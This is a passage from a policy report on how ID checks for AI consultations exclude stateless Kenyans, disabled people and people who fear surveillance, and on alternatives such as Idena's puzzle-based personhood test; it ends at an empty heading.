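People could enrol only if they already had state-issued documents. The Nubian Rights Forum argued that this would extend the old discrimination to healthcare, housing and every other service that came to depend on the number. The petitioners in Garissa feared that people without a national ID would have to register as foreigners.

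The government argued that the register rested on existing citizenship and registration laws, which nobody was challenging in that case. The court largely agreed in January 2020, according to Melbourne Law School's summary of the judgment, *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others*. It found no evidence that the new law treated Nubians differently from other Kenyans, and said complaints about vetting belonged in a separate case. It recognised that people without documents or with poor biometrics might be left out and wanted clear regulations to address this, but did not think the risk made the system unconstitutional. It struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest to go ahead once proper regulations were in force.

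The ruling makes legal sense because a court has to judge the law in front of it. But a law that requires the same document from everyone can still exclude a minority if officials elsewhere make that document harder for the minority to get. The Nubians objected to the combined effect of the two systems, and no single part of the government had to answer for that effect.

Huduma Namba eventually failed over privacy. In October 2021 the High Court of Kenya (2021) quashed the decision to issue Huduma cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data as the law required.

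Its successor, Maisha Namba, combines a unique number, a card with a chip, a digital ID and a new master population register. A court suspended it in December 2023, again because there was no data protection assessment, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reported. Another judge lifted that order in February 2024. In July 2024, after Haki na Sheria sued, a court halted the programme again because the damage would be hard to undo if the scheme proved unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*. The judge let it resume in August, with the constitutional challenge still undecided.

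The suspensions also kept people without papers. The Maisha card is the current version of the national ID, so when printing stops, nobody can get a first card or replace a lost one. By February 2024, 600,000 applications were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. Haki na Sheria and its allies went to court to protect people the system excludes, but the suspensions they won left many others without IDs for several months. The government could have avoided the first suspension by doing the assessment whose absence had already stopped Huduma Namba.

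### After the 2025 proclamation

President William Ruto announced in April 2024 that he was abolishing the vetting of certain ethnic groups, according to Kisia (2025). In February 2025 he signed a proclamation in Wajir that ended extra vetting and ethnic profiling in all border counties. Applicants still have to prove their citizenship, but local chiefs, rather than committees in Nairobi, now check it using biometric technology. The change may be overdue, but Ruto also had electoral reasons to make it before the 2027 election. Kujenga Amani notes that he had lost support elsewhere and that the three main Somali counties have over 600,000 registered voters.

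So far it has not led to a surge in applications in Wajir. In July 2026 the county's governor, Ahmed Abdullahi, said that numbers "remain extremely low" and that hundreds of thousands of adults there still had no ID, according to The Star's *Governor Abdullahi rallies chiefs to boost ID registration and voter enlisting* (2026). More than 5,000 secondary school students in the county who were old enough for a card had none. Kenya as a whole had no shortage of cards. It produced 1.5 million between January and May, according to Ibrahim's *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records* (2026).

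Abdullahi mainly called for publicity campaigns and for registering students at school. He also offered to help registration officers reach remote areas, which suggests that distance is part of the problem. People whose parents and older siblings were refused IDs for years may also be slow to believe that the rules have changed. In Kilifi, on the coast, herding communities have accused the registrar's office of continuing rigorous vetting despite the president's directive, according to Okwembah's *Pastoralist communities in Kilifi decry discrimination in issuance of IDs*.

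Abdullahi described the remaining requirement as simple: "for your chief to know you and your parents." This is a form of vouching, and it has the same weakness as India's introducers. It suits a family that has lived in one village for generations, but is much harder for someone whose family moves with its animals or who grew up in Dadaab. The proclamation also doesn't help people in the refugee database, because the fingerprint check will stop them even if their chief has known them since birth.

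### Whether inclusion is enough

In her work on statelessness, Manby argues against judging an ID system by how many people it includes, as development agencies often do. Registering a person doesn't settle their nationality, and it can make their position worse if the register records their nationality wrongly. Even a special ID for stateless people could become an inferior status that their children inherit, unless it leads to a nationality.

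Kenya's refugee database is a good example of what she means. The 40,000 Kenyans its modern biometric system registered would have been better off if it had missed them, even though registering them counts as a success when measured by coverage alone.

One reply is that registration is a first step that often leads to recognition. The Garissa case supports this. The petitioners won partly because they could show birth certificates, their parents' identity cards and certificates from Kenyan schools. Manby calls birth registration the most important starting point, since most nationality laws depend on where and when a person was born and who their parents are. She also observes that where registration brings benefits, as with Aadhaar, people soon treat it as a sign of citizenship. That can help someone whose status is in doubt, but it also gives officials a reason to hold back enrolment, as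 they did in Assam.

The same people's two registrations had opposite effects. A court can work out someone's nationality from the facts on a birth certificate, but the refugee database recorded a conclusion about their nationality, which officials then refused to question. Registration seems to help when it preserves evidence and someone has a duty to consider that evidence. Manby suggests building this duty into the software, so that clerks must record the reason for any refusal and can't close an application until someone has resolved the person's status.

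None of this would be enough for everyone. Human Rights Watch calls the people in the refugee database "de facto stateless", but they were always Kenyans in law, and correcting their records would give them what they need. People who cannot prove a claim to any nationality have no correct record to restore, and Manby says the law has to change for them.

### What a consultation inherits

Anthropic's identity check accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. An AI consultation with the same rule would exclude Kenyans who can't get the national ID, because they can't get a driving licence or a passport without it. If 30% of a group lacked each document, and the gaps were independent, only about 3% would lack all three (0.3³ = 0.027). If the other two documents both depend on the ID, everyone in the 30% without the ID lacks all three. To widen access,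 an organiser has to accept a document that doesn't depend on the national ID.

The organiser would also be adopting each listed country's decisions about who its citizens are, including Kenya's. Nobody at an AI company chose to exclude Amina Saida, and nobody there would notice if she tried to join and failed, or if a proclamation in Wajir or a court order in Nairobi changed who could take part.

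Accepting refugee cards would let some of the people in Kenya's database take part, but if the organiser used the cards to sort participants by nationality, a Kenyan who had never been to Somalia would be counted as a Somali refugee. The sample would then appear to include more refugees than it did. Asking participants to state their own nationality would avoid this.

The 26,000 people still waiting for clearance are a tiny share of Kenyans, but their number equals about 4% of the registered voters in the three main Somali counties. A consultation on AI ought to hear about their experience. Officials trust a correct fingerprint match over a parent's identity card, and these people had no decision more than six years after the government began reviewing such cases. They may have firm views on whether an AI system should be able to refuse someone a service without human review.

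Most consultations don't need to know a participant's nationality. They could accept what Manby calls functional ID, a card issued for one purpose, such as a clinic or student card. The man who couldn't rent a graduation gown had enrolled at his college with a birth certificate and school papers, and his student card made him less afraid of arrest in Nairobi. Functional IDs are easier to forge than passports, and verification software may have no issuer's records to check them against. An organiser could limit that risk by capping how many people join with them and by comparing the results with and without their answers.

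## Disabled people and face, fingerprint and iris checks

Someone can hold a valid document, own a good phone and want to take part, and still fail an identity check because of a disability. Most checks are designed for users who can see the screen, hold a phone steady and move their head or eyes on request. India's Supreme Court ruled on this problem in April 2025. The US government has tested document-and-selfie checks on almost 4,000 people, but didn't record who was disabled.

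### The instruction to blink

Pragya Prasun survived an acid attack and cannot blink. When she tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch in July 2023, staff insisted that she blink for the camera, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired* (Roy, 2025) reports that the bank later made an exception for her. She and other survivors went to court, saying that the blinking requirement had also stopped them from buying SIM cards.

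Indian law requires banks to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, which is known as "know your customer" (KYC). The rules for digital KYC call for a "live photograph", and many firms asked people to blink to show that the camera wasn't pointed at a printed picture.

The court heard the case together with one brought by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer. He had trouble lining up his face with a camera he couldn't see, because the software gave too little guidance. Other common steps included reading out a code that flashed on the screen and entering a one-time code within 30 seconds.

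The regulators replied that they had never made blinking compulsory. India's central bank said that officials on a video call could ask varied questions instead. The securities regulator said that firms also accept other signs of life, including nodding and facial expressions. The telecoms department had ended paper applications for SIM cards in January 2024, then restored them for disabled customers that March after Prasun complained. The regulators may be right, but this did little to help customers at the bank, where staff seem to have treated blinking as a legal requirement.

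### Where each check fails

Face matching can fail in two ways for someone with a facial difference. The software may not find a face it can measure, or the face may no longer resemble the ID photograph because of an injury or surgery. A new document with a current photograph should help with the second problem but not the first.

Liveness checks depend on movement. Someone with a paralysed or fused neck can't turn their head for Prolific's selfie video, and a person with a tremor may struggle to hold the phone still enough for the video or a sharp photograph of their document. Applicants with poor sight may have to follow the on-screen instructions without their glasses. Prolific's guidance doesn't offer an alternative liveness check.

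Fingerprint checks exclude people who have no fingers and many whose prints have worn away. At enrolment, 0.14% of people had fingerprints and irises that were both too poor for UIDAI to use. The same share of today's Aadhaar holders would be about 1.9 million people. People in this group can have an Aadhaar number, but they still have to find a way to authenticate each time they use it.

Iris scans need a clear image of the iris pattern, which some people can't provide. People with aniridia are born with little or no iris. Nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, can blur the image, and a scarred cornea can hide the iris. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) adds older people whose irises have changed with age. World's Orb checks for contact lenses with false iris patterns, so it may also reject people who wear a printed lens to cover a damaged eye. A service that accepted only Orb scans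 would exclude these people.

The Aadhaar figures don't separate disabled people from everyone else, so they can't show how often scans fail for people with conditions such as nystagmus. Simte and the Supreme Court describe who has trouble but don't give failure rates.

Blind people may be stopped before the camera opens. Many use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. The court found that many verification platforms don't work with screen readers, leave form fields unlabelled or present essential information only as pictures. It also found that some are too complicated for people with intellectual or learning disabilities. An organiser can fix much of this without making the check easier to cheat, for example by labelling form fields or adding a voice that tells the user to move the phone to the left.

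A helper can solve many of these problems, but the help itself may cause the person to fail the check. India's rules for digital KYC forbid anyone else from appearing in the live photograph. Jain also asked the court to stop banks from rejecting customers for being prompted during the check. Banks have some reason to be suspicious, since a fraudster might coach or threaten an account holder from off camera. On video, this can look much like a relative telling a blind person where to face.

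People who rely on helpers also lose privacy. A helper may see the ID number and the one-time code, and in a consultation may see the answers too. A disabled person might not speak freely about whether AI should replace human carers while their own carer is holding the phone.

### What the court decided

Justice Mahadevan (2025) wrote the judgment for a two-judge bench in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*. He relied on India's 2016 disability law, which gives the petitioners a right to accessible services and to reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments that let a disabled person use a service on equal terms. He also relied on Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and liberty. He concluded that digital access is now part of the right to life because people increasingly depend on digital platforms for healthcare, education, banking and welfare. He therefore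 found that the state has a constitutional duty to make digital services accessible to disabled people, and also to rural, older and poorer people and linguistic minorities.

The court issued 20 directions. It required the central bank to tell firms to adopt liveness checks other than blinking. Firms had to accept a thumbprint in place of a signature, undergo regular accessibility audits and involve blind people in testing new apps. The court also ordered that the paper process for SIM cards continue and that a human officer be able to override the software when it rejected someone because of a disability. Customers who had passed a check once were to have a way to share the result with other institutions. This would especially help people whom the software rejects every time, because they would have to persuade a human only once.

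Another direction required firms to record the type and percentage of a customer's disability so that they could offer suitable help. Disabled people would then have to disclose more than other customers to get the same service. An AI consultation could avoid this by letting everyone choose between several checks without giving a reason.

The judgment is about banks, phone companies and government services. Mahadevan also refers to "equal participation in public life", so the reasoning would probably cover a government consultation on AI that required a face check. It is less likely to cover a company's survey about its chatbot, which is not an essential service.

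### Progress since the ruling

Regulators changed their instructions within months. Two weeks after the judgment, the Department of Telecommunications told phone companies to comply (*Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025*, 2025). The securities regulator issued a circular that May, which TaxGuru cites. In August the Reserve Bank of India (2025) added a sentence to its rules for video checks: "The liveness check shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs." Bank officers must also record their reasons for rejecting someone, according to the law firm Saraf and Partners (2025).

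The technology has been slower to change. The central bank's August amendment also added Aadhaar face authentication to its rules by name. Fifteen months later, Jain was back in court because many blind people still couldn't complete face authentication without help. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the judges threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings unless they set out what they had done and gave a fixed timetable. If offices come to rely on face authentication instead of fingerprints, the check will become easier for labourers but harder for blind people.

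The dispute has also spread to examinations. Bakshi (2026) reports in *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Alternative Verification Methods* that the court agreed to hear a plea from a disabled candidate who wants other ways to prove identity for NEET, the national entrance exam for medical courses.

### The American test of five systems

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides services to federal agencies, wanted to know whether remote identity checks work equally well for different groups. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 adults, who used their own phones to photograph a driving licence or state ID card and take a selfie, once for each of five commercial systems. The researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to remove fraud, and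 counted every false rejection, whether the cause was a poor photograph, the document check, the liveness check or the face match.

They gave the systems animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

| System | False rejections | Groups outside the margin for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders did better |
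| Dingo | 15.8% | Black people and people with the darkest skin did worse |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Participants rated their own skin on a scale of ten shades, and 576 chose one of the four darkest. One system, Dingo, rejected this group significantly more often than average. Three other systems came close to the limit for this group without crossing it.

"None" in the table means only that no difference was large enough to rule out chance. Badger's margin was 7.9 percentage points, so a group it rejected 22% of the time would still have counted as equal to its 14.3% average.

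These failure rates are much higher than the 3% assumed for the well-placed group in the invented example at the start of the report. If 89.5% of that group passed the match, as with Marmot, the process would admit about 650 people per 1,000 instead of 705. With Hedgehog it would admit about 341. The comparison is rough because the American rates also include failures of the document check, and participants never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again.

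The study didn't measure disability. GSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the characteristics the study recorded: ethnicity, race, gender, age, income, education and skin tone. GSA acknowledged that disabled people might be unable to take part, because they would need to photograph themselves and an ID card using functions that their devices might lack. It said it was looking into more accessible methods.

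Fatima and colleagues also left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five systems. They note that this may make the error rates look too low, since people who drop out may be less comfortable with the technology. Anyone who couldn't frame their face or hold the card steady would have had good reason to give up, so the study provides little evidence about the people most likely to fail every time.

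### Failing once and failing always

A false rejection rate of 2% could mean that everyone fails one time in 50, or that one person in 50 always fails. Suppose 10,000 people try to join a consultation and each gets three attempts. If failures are random and independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.02³, or eight in a million, so probably nobody is excluded. If the same 2% always fail, 200 people are excluded however many attempts they get. In both cases, the organiser would see a 2% failure rate on the first attempt.

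Real systems probably have both kinds of failure. If a share *p* of people always fail, and everyone else has an independent chance *q* of failing each attempt, the share still excluded after *k* attempts is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*^*k*.

Extra attempts reduce only the second term. If all the failures in Marmot's 10.5% rate were random, about 0.1% of people would still be excluded after three attempts. But the rate would also be 10.5% if 2% of people always failed and everyone else failed 8.7% of the time. In that case, about 2.1% would still be excluded, about 18 times as many.

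The American data could help to show which is closer to the truth, because the same people tried all five systems. If failing one system had no bearing on failing the others, the share who failed all five would be

0.105 × 0.143 × 0.146 × 0.158 × 0.531 ≈ 0.0002,

or less than one person in the whole study. If several dozen people failed all five, that would be strong evidence of persistent failure. Fatima and colleagues don't report the number. They would also need to look at the causes, since each participant used the same ID card throughout, and a scratched card can fail repeatedly but is easy to replace.

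Adding a single "disabled" category to such a study would not be enough. Many wheelchair users can take a selfie without trouble, so averaging their results with those of blind people could make a check look tolerable even if almost no blind person can pass it. Researchers would need to follow individuals over several attempts and record the impairments that affect each step.

### Retries, reviewers and other checks

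Companies can respond to false rejections by allowing more attempts or a human review, as Anthropic does, or by offering a different check. More attempts help with random failures such as glare on a card, but not if someone can't blink, and another document doesn't help a person who can't get their face into the frame.

Human review is more promising, but Prasun was already dealing with people when the bank turned her away. Reviewers need to know which parts of the check are optional and have the authority to waive them, which is why the court's override matters. Review also usually begins after a submission, so a blind person who never manages to take a selfie needs someone to contact before the check begins. The court ordered helplines for this purpose, with staff who can guide people through the process by voice or video.

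Offering a different kind of check works best when the alternatives depend on different abilities. A fingerprint may suit a blind person, and a face scan may suit a labourer with worn hands, but someone who is blind and has worn hands may fail both. Many of the Aadhaar users whose fingerprints failed were in a similar position. Paper forms are also a problem for blind people, who usually need someone to read the forms aloud and fill them in.

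A video call with a trained person is probably the most flexible alternative, as long as deaf people can get captions or a sign language interpreter. It isn't expensive at the scale of most AI consultations. If 2% of 1,000 participants needed a 15-minute call, the organiser would pay for five hours of staff time.

Fatima and colleagues argue that even a 10% error rate in remote checks may be acceptable if people would otherwise have to travel to an office, or if the agency would have to rely on details that are easier to misuse, such as a birth date and social security number. This argument is reasonable for an agency that pays benefits but weaker for a consultation. One false answer does far less damage than a stolen payment, so the organiser can accept less certainty about the identity of the few people who can't pass the standard check.

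Any exception also has to cover later checks. Prolific repeats its selfie check, so someone whom support staff admitted without the head turn could lose their account the next time unless the exception stayed on their record.

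## People who fear being identified: refugees, undocumented migrants and the privacy-wary

Some people hold a valid document and could pass a face match, but don't want to show the document or have their face scanned. In the invented example of the four gates, 40% of the badly placed group who reached the last gate were unwilling to go through it. Some people who refuse have seen a government or an aid agency pass on information that they, or people like them, gave for another purpose. An organiser might overlook this and say that they chose not to take part.

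### The Rohingya lists

Over 800,000 Rohingya have fled or been driven from Myanmar to Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began registering them jointly. Officers took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, and asked about each family's place of origin and relatives abroad. Every refugee over 12 then got a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other aid.

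Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reported that between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar's government the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, along with biometric and other data on each person. Myanmar was to decide who was eligible to return, and approved about 42,000. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those sent from 2019 onwards used data from its joint registration with Bangladesh.

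Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said they had thought the registration was only for aid and a headcount. One of the few who could read English later found "yes" marked on his receipt beside sharing his data with Myanmar, though nobody had asked him. The only person who remembered being asked said he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card.

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff asked each family separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice, and gave the same aid to families who refused. The agency conceded to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped some refugees.

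The 24 interviews can't show how many people understood the question, especially since 21 of the interviewees were on the list Myanmar had approved. The totals are better evidence. UNHCR put the refugee population at about 880,000, so Bangladesh sent the names of roughly 94% of the refugees. If it sent only the names of people who had agreed, at most about 6% refused. Yet refugees had protested in the camps in November 2018, partly because they feared the data would be used to force them back. It seems likely that many either didn't understand what they were agreeing to or felt unable to say no.

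By the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any of them to return, and UNHCR said it had found no harm in its monitoring. But all 21 interviewees on the approved list had left their huts and hidden in other camps.

Accepting refugee cards would help stateless people who have no passport, but it wouldn't reassure someone who connects the card with those lists. Refugees registered despite their fears because they needed to eat, and they have no comparable reason to register for a survey about chatbots. Rahman, in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once someone has collected or shared it. Refugees who can't undo their first registration can still decline another one.

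### Tax and health records in the United States

Undocumented migrants in the United States can pay income tax with a number that the Internal Revenue Service issues to people who can't get a Social Security number. Past administrations assured them that filing wouldn't put them at risk of deportation, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026).

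In April 2025, the departments that oversee the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed an agreement to share taxpayers' addresses. ICE asked for more than 1.2 million addresses that June, and the IRS supplied them for about 47,000 people, according to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration.

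The law requires ICE to supply an address for a person before the IRS can release the one it holds. The IRS automated this check with software that accepted any entry containing a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a ZIP code. TIGTA found that the software had accepted entries saying the person had refused to give an address, followed by digits that aren't a real ZIP code. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the records it released had such faults. TIGTA also found that ICE had not fixed all the problems that an earlier review had identified in how securely it handled tax data.

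Courts have objected more to how the IRS carried out its agreement to share taxpayer data with ICE than to the agreement itself. One judge declined to block the agreement in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. In a separate case, a judge ordered the IRS in November 2025 to stop sharing data except in strict compliance with the law. According to Brookings, a second court ruled against the sharing in February 2026, and ICE may no longer use the data it received. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the November order in September. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it would keep using every lawful tool to find people with final removal orders, and these rulings do not prohibit a more careful version of the agreement.

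The US government has also given immigration officials access to health data. In 2013, ICE adopted a policy of not using data from federal health programmes for immigration enforcement. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* describes a July 2025 agreement that gave immigration officials access to the personal data of millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. ICE then formally withdrew the 2013 policy, as NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports. After a federal judge limited what the health agency could share, the transfers were allowed to resume in January 2026 while 22 states continued their lawsuit, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*.

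People who had enrolled under the old promise could not take their details back. An AI company that promises to keep ID images private may mean it, but a participant also has to consider what a future government could demand and what the company's next owner might agree to.

Answering a question honestly can create a record that puts someone at risk. The IRS's draft tax form for 2026 would require every filer to state whether they are a citizen, a US national or authorised to work (Sweet, 2026, *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status*). Officials say this will stop people from claiming tax credits they aren't entitled to. An undocumented filer would have to either declare their status or commit a felony by lying. A consultation that asked participants to confirm they were legal residents would give them a similar choice even if it never checked documents,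 though lying would not be a felony.

### What people did and what they said

The evidence on tax filing is thin. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026) describes a Maryland firm that lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of the total. A California preparer quoted in TurnTo23's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) lost about a third of their clients. But some of the Maryland firm's clients had been deported or had moved away, so its losses don't show how many people stayed and stopped filing. The Yale Budget Lab's estimate that the government could lose between $147 billion and $479 billion over ten years is a forecast that also includes the effects of deportations and lower migration.

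There are better figures on benefits. Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, studied a part of the state's health insurance programme that mostly covers undocumented adults. Enrolment fell by about 70,000 in the second half of 2025, from nearly 1.45 million, as immigration arrests rose sharply. They divided the fall into three parts:

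- 33,400 people would have left if enrolment had followed the trend among other adults in the programme.
- Up to 13,700 losses could be the direct result of arrests.
- The remaining 22,900 are consistent with eligible people staying away out of fear.

The last group is about 1.6% of those enrolled in June. Ong and colleagues do not call this proof. The governor had proposed in May freezing enrolment for undocumented adults, which may have discouraged some people, and the remainder could also include migrants who left California without being arrested.

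The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) examined the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Between January and November 2025, the number of respondents fell by 16.6% among immigrants who were not citizens, compared with 5.6% among naturalised immigrants and 6.2% among people born in the United States. The survey is confidential and is used only for statistics.

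Taken at face value, the weighted results meant that the adult immigrant population had shrunk by 1.86 million. Working backwards from job growth, the St. Louis Fed's economists estimated that the true loss was between 123,000 and 627,000. If they are right, at least two-thirds of the apparent fall came from people who were still in the country but had stopped answering the survey. The estimate is sensitive to the job figures, and a revision to them accounts for the whole width of that range.

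Camarota and Zeigler (2025) argue in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey* that the decline is very likely real. They work for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. After the government reweighted the survey in 2026, the Center's *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* put the fall since January 2025 at 1.1 million, closer to the St. Louis Fed's range but still well above it.

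The extra drop among non-citizens was much larger in households new to the survey than in those interviewed before, which suggests that reluctance explains at least part of it. Departures alone should have reduced both groups, although households that had stayed at one address for a year may also have been less likely to leave.

Stated fear is much more widespread than any of these measured changes. In a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, about three in four likely undocumented immigrants and about a third of immigrants in the country legally said they avoided things such as travel, medical care, work or other public places. But such answers depend heavily on the question. In another survey, cited by Ong and colleagues, only 13% of likely undocumented immigrants reported avoiding routine activities.

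A simple model may explain why so many people are afraid and so few give up their health insurance. Suppose someone gains *b* by signing up, and there is a chance *p* that doing so exposes them to a loss *L*. They should sign up only if

*b* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone who fears being identified would lose $100,000 if exposed, and that insurance is worth $5,000 to them. They should enrol unless they think the chance of exposure is above 5%. If a survey pays $10, they should refuse if they think the chance is above one in 10,000. Fear that barely reduces enrolment in a benefit programme could therefore keep the same people out of a consultation.

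This applies to some citizens too. About 70% of undocumented immigrants live with citizens or legal residents, according to figures Ong and colleagues cite, so a citizen who submits a driving licence may also reveal an undocumented parent's address. *Fear of deportation is keeping immigrant residents out* (2026) describes a pilot study in which UC Irvine researchers interviewed 24 people in Long Beach, California, and found that fear of enforcement was affecting democratic participation even among US citizens with undocumented relatives. The study is too small to show how common this is, but taking part in local civic life resembles answering an AI consultation more than filing a tax return does.

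### Wary without facing deportation

Some people who don't fear immigration officers still have reasons to avoid an identity check. A dissident living abroad may worry that their home government will learn what they said. Someone who moved in secret to escape a violent partner may not want to share a driving licence that shows their new address. Others distrust the company asking for ID, as some Claude users did when Anthropic began sending people to Persona for ID checks.

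In PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), 67% of Americans agreed that the freedom to criticise the government without fear of punishment seemed less protected than in previous years. This is an opinion and doesn't show that they have stopped criticising the government, but it is another reason why people might not want to show a passport before answering questions about police use of AI.

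Collecting IDs can put people at risk even when the collector intends no harm. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had broken into the systems of an outside customer-service provider and might have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, who had sent them in for appeals about their age. Discord had collected the images to keep children out of adult spaces and hadn't sold them or given them to the police, but a contractor needed to see them.

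The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold a copy of an image and how long they keep it. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, an image that three organisations keep for five years has a 14% chance of leaking at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁵). If only one organisation holds the image and deletes it after a month, the chance is below 0.1%. The 1% is invented, but an organiser can lower the risk by using fewer holders and deleting images sooner, even without knowing the true rate.

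### What cryptography can hide

A zero-knowledge proof, like the one World ID uses, can hide a participant's identity from the people running a consultation, but not from the office that enrolled them. If that office examines a passport before issuing an anonymous credential, the participant must trust its staff to delete any copy.

How much cryptography helps depends on what the person fears. A dissident is mainly afraid that someone will connect their name to their answers, and cryptography can break that connection. An undocumented migrant is more likely to be afraid of appearing on a list at all, because the enrolment office may hold a photograph and an address that immigration officers would want. Hiding the migrant's answers doesn't protect those records.

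Even when cryptography protects a dissident's identity, other information can reveal it. A written answer may mention a job, a village or a court case that identifies its author. The website may record an IP address. If only two people from a small exile community take part, anyone who knows the community can guess which of them wrote what.

A protection can affect people's decisions only if they believe in it. According to UNHCR, the Rohingya man who was asked for his consent could have refused and kept his access to aid, but he didn't believe he could. In the United States, the first Trump administration widened a rule under which using public benefits could count against immigrants. KFF Health News reports that some families kept avoiding benefits even after courts blocked the rule and President Biden rescinded it. Few participants can check a cryptographic proof, so most will judge it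 by whether they trust the person who explains it. Publishing the code therefore does little to reassure people who already distrust the organiser.

### When the refusers think differently

People who refuse an identity check because they dislike surveillance, such as those who avoid World's Orb, may well have different views from other people on privacy, policing or what an AI system should be allowed to remember. It is less clear whether people who lack a birth certificate have unusual views on AI.

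Suppose a consultation asks whether chatbots should report users to the police when they suspect a crime. In this invented public, 30% of people care strongly about privacy, and 80% of them oppose the idea, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 52% are opposed:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.52

Now half of the privacy-minded group refuse the identity check, and so do 10% of the others:

(0.15 × 0.80 + 0.63 × 0.40) / (0.15 + 0.63) ≈ 0.48

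The result has changed from a narrow majority against reporting to a narrow majority for it, though the same sample could still accurately show how formal people think a chatbot should sound.

Weighting would probably not correct the error, because people who value privacy don't all share an age, region or level of education. The Current Population Survey, for example, weights its responses to match the known population by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but not by citizenship. When fewer non-citizens responded, the weights of similar people who did respond went up, and the estimated native-born population rose by 3.8 million in ten months, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about one million. An AI consultation that weighted by ethnicity could likewise publish balanced demographics while replacing Latino immigrants who are afraid to take part with Latino citizens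 who have no such fear.

Refusal may bias AI value input in this way, but this is still a hypothesis. The American figures suggest that fear keeps some people from taking part, but they don't measure what those people think about AI. The effect could also be small, since many people who say they care about privacy hand over personal details in exchange for very little.

An organiser could test at low cost whether an identity check drives away people who are wary of surveillance. It could invite a random sample, ask everyone two or three questions about surveillance before mentioning the check, and then compare the answers of those who continue with the answers of those who leave. A large difference would suggest that the results of every later question about surveillance may be biased. A small difference would be only partly reassuring, because the most wary people may never open the invitation.

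## Proof of personhood without a state document: Idena and personhood credentials

A person who has no papers, or is afraid to show them, could still join a consultation if the organiser had another way to count them only once. World scans people's irises. Other projects rely on friends who vouch for one another. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, relied on the fact that nobody can be in two places at the same time. In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman reconstructed Idena's history up to May 2022, largely from public transaction records. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman also owns its tokens, but their account is unflattering.

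### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena requires no name, document or body scan. Every one to three weeks, all its users log in at the same moment and have two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other users. Each puzzle shows a set of photographs in two orders, one that tells a story and one that makes no sense, and the user has to pick the story. Someone trying to validate two accounts would have to solve twelve puzzles in the same two minutes. Ohlhaver and her co-authors think a few quick people managed this and hardly anyone managed three accounts, but they had only anecdotal evidence.

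Users earned tokens for passing and for running software that helped maintain the network's shared ledger. Idena locked a fifth of these earnings inside the account, and withdrawing them cancelled the account's verified status. This made accounts risky to buy, because a seller who still knew the secret key could withdraw the locked tokens and leave the buyer with an unverified account. The buyer would also have had to keep solving puzzles for the account. These rules seem to have worked, since bots didn't pass and outright sales of accounts didn't become common during the study period.

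Idena's test excludes different people than a passport check does. Blind people can't solve its photo puzzles, and some people need more than the two minutes allowed. Sessions in those years began at 13:30 UTC, which is early morning in California and around midnight in Sydney. Ide and Sharma (2025) reviewed several of these systems in *Personhood Credentials* before interviewing people about them, and found Idena's test difficult for newcomers.

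Idena also depends on puzzles that AI can't solve. In August 2022 it added noise to the photographs to hinder image recognition, but that is unlikely to stop current models for long. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge in a widely used Google test in no more attempts than a person needs. An organiser who copied Idena now would need a different test.

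### People hired to pass the test

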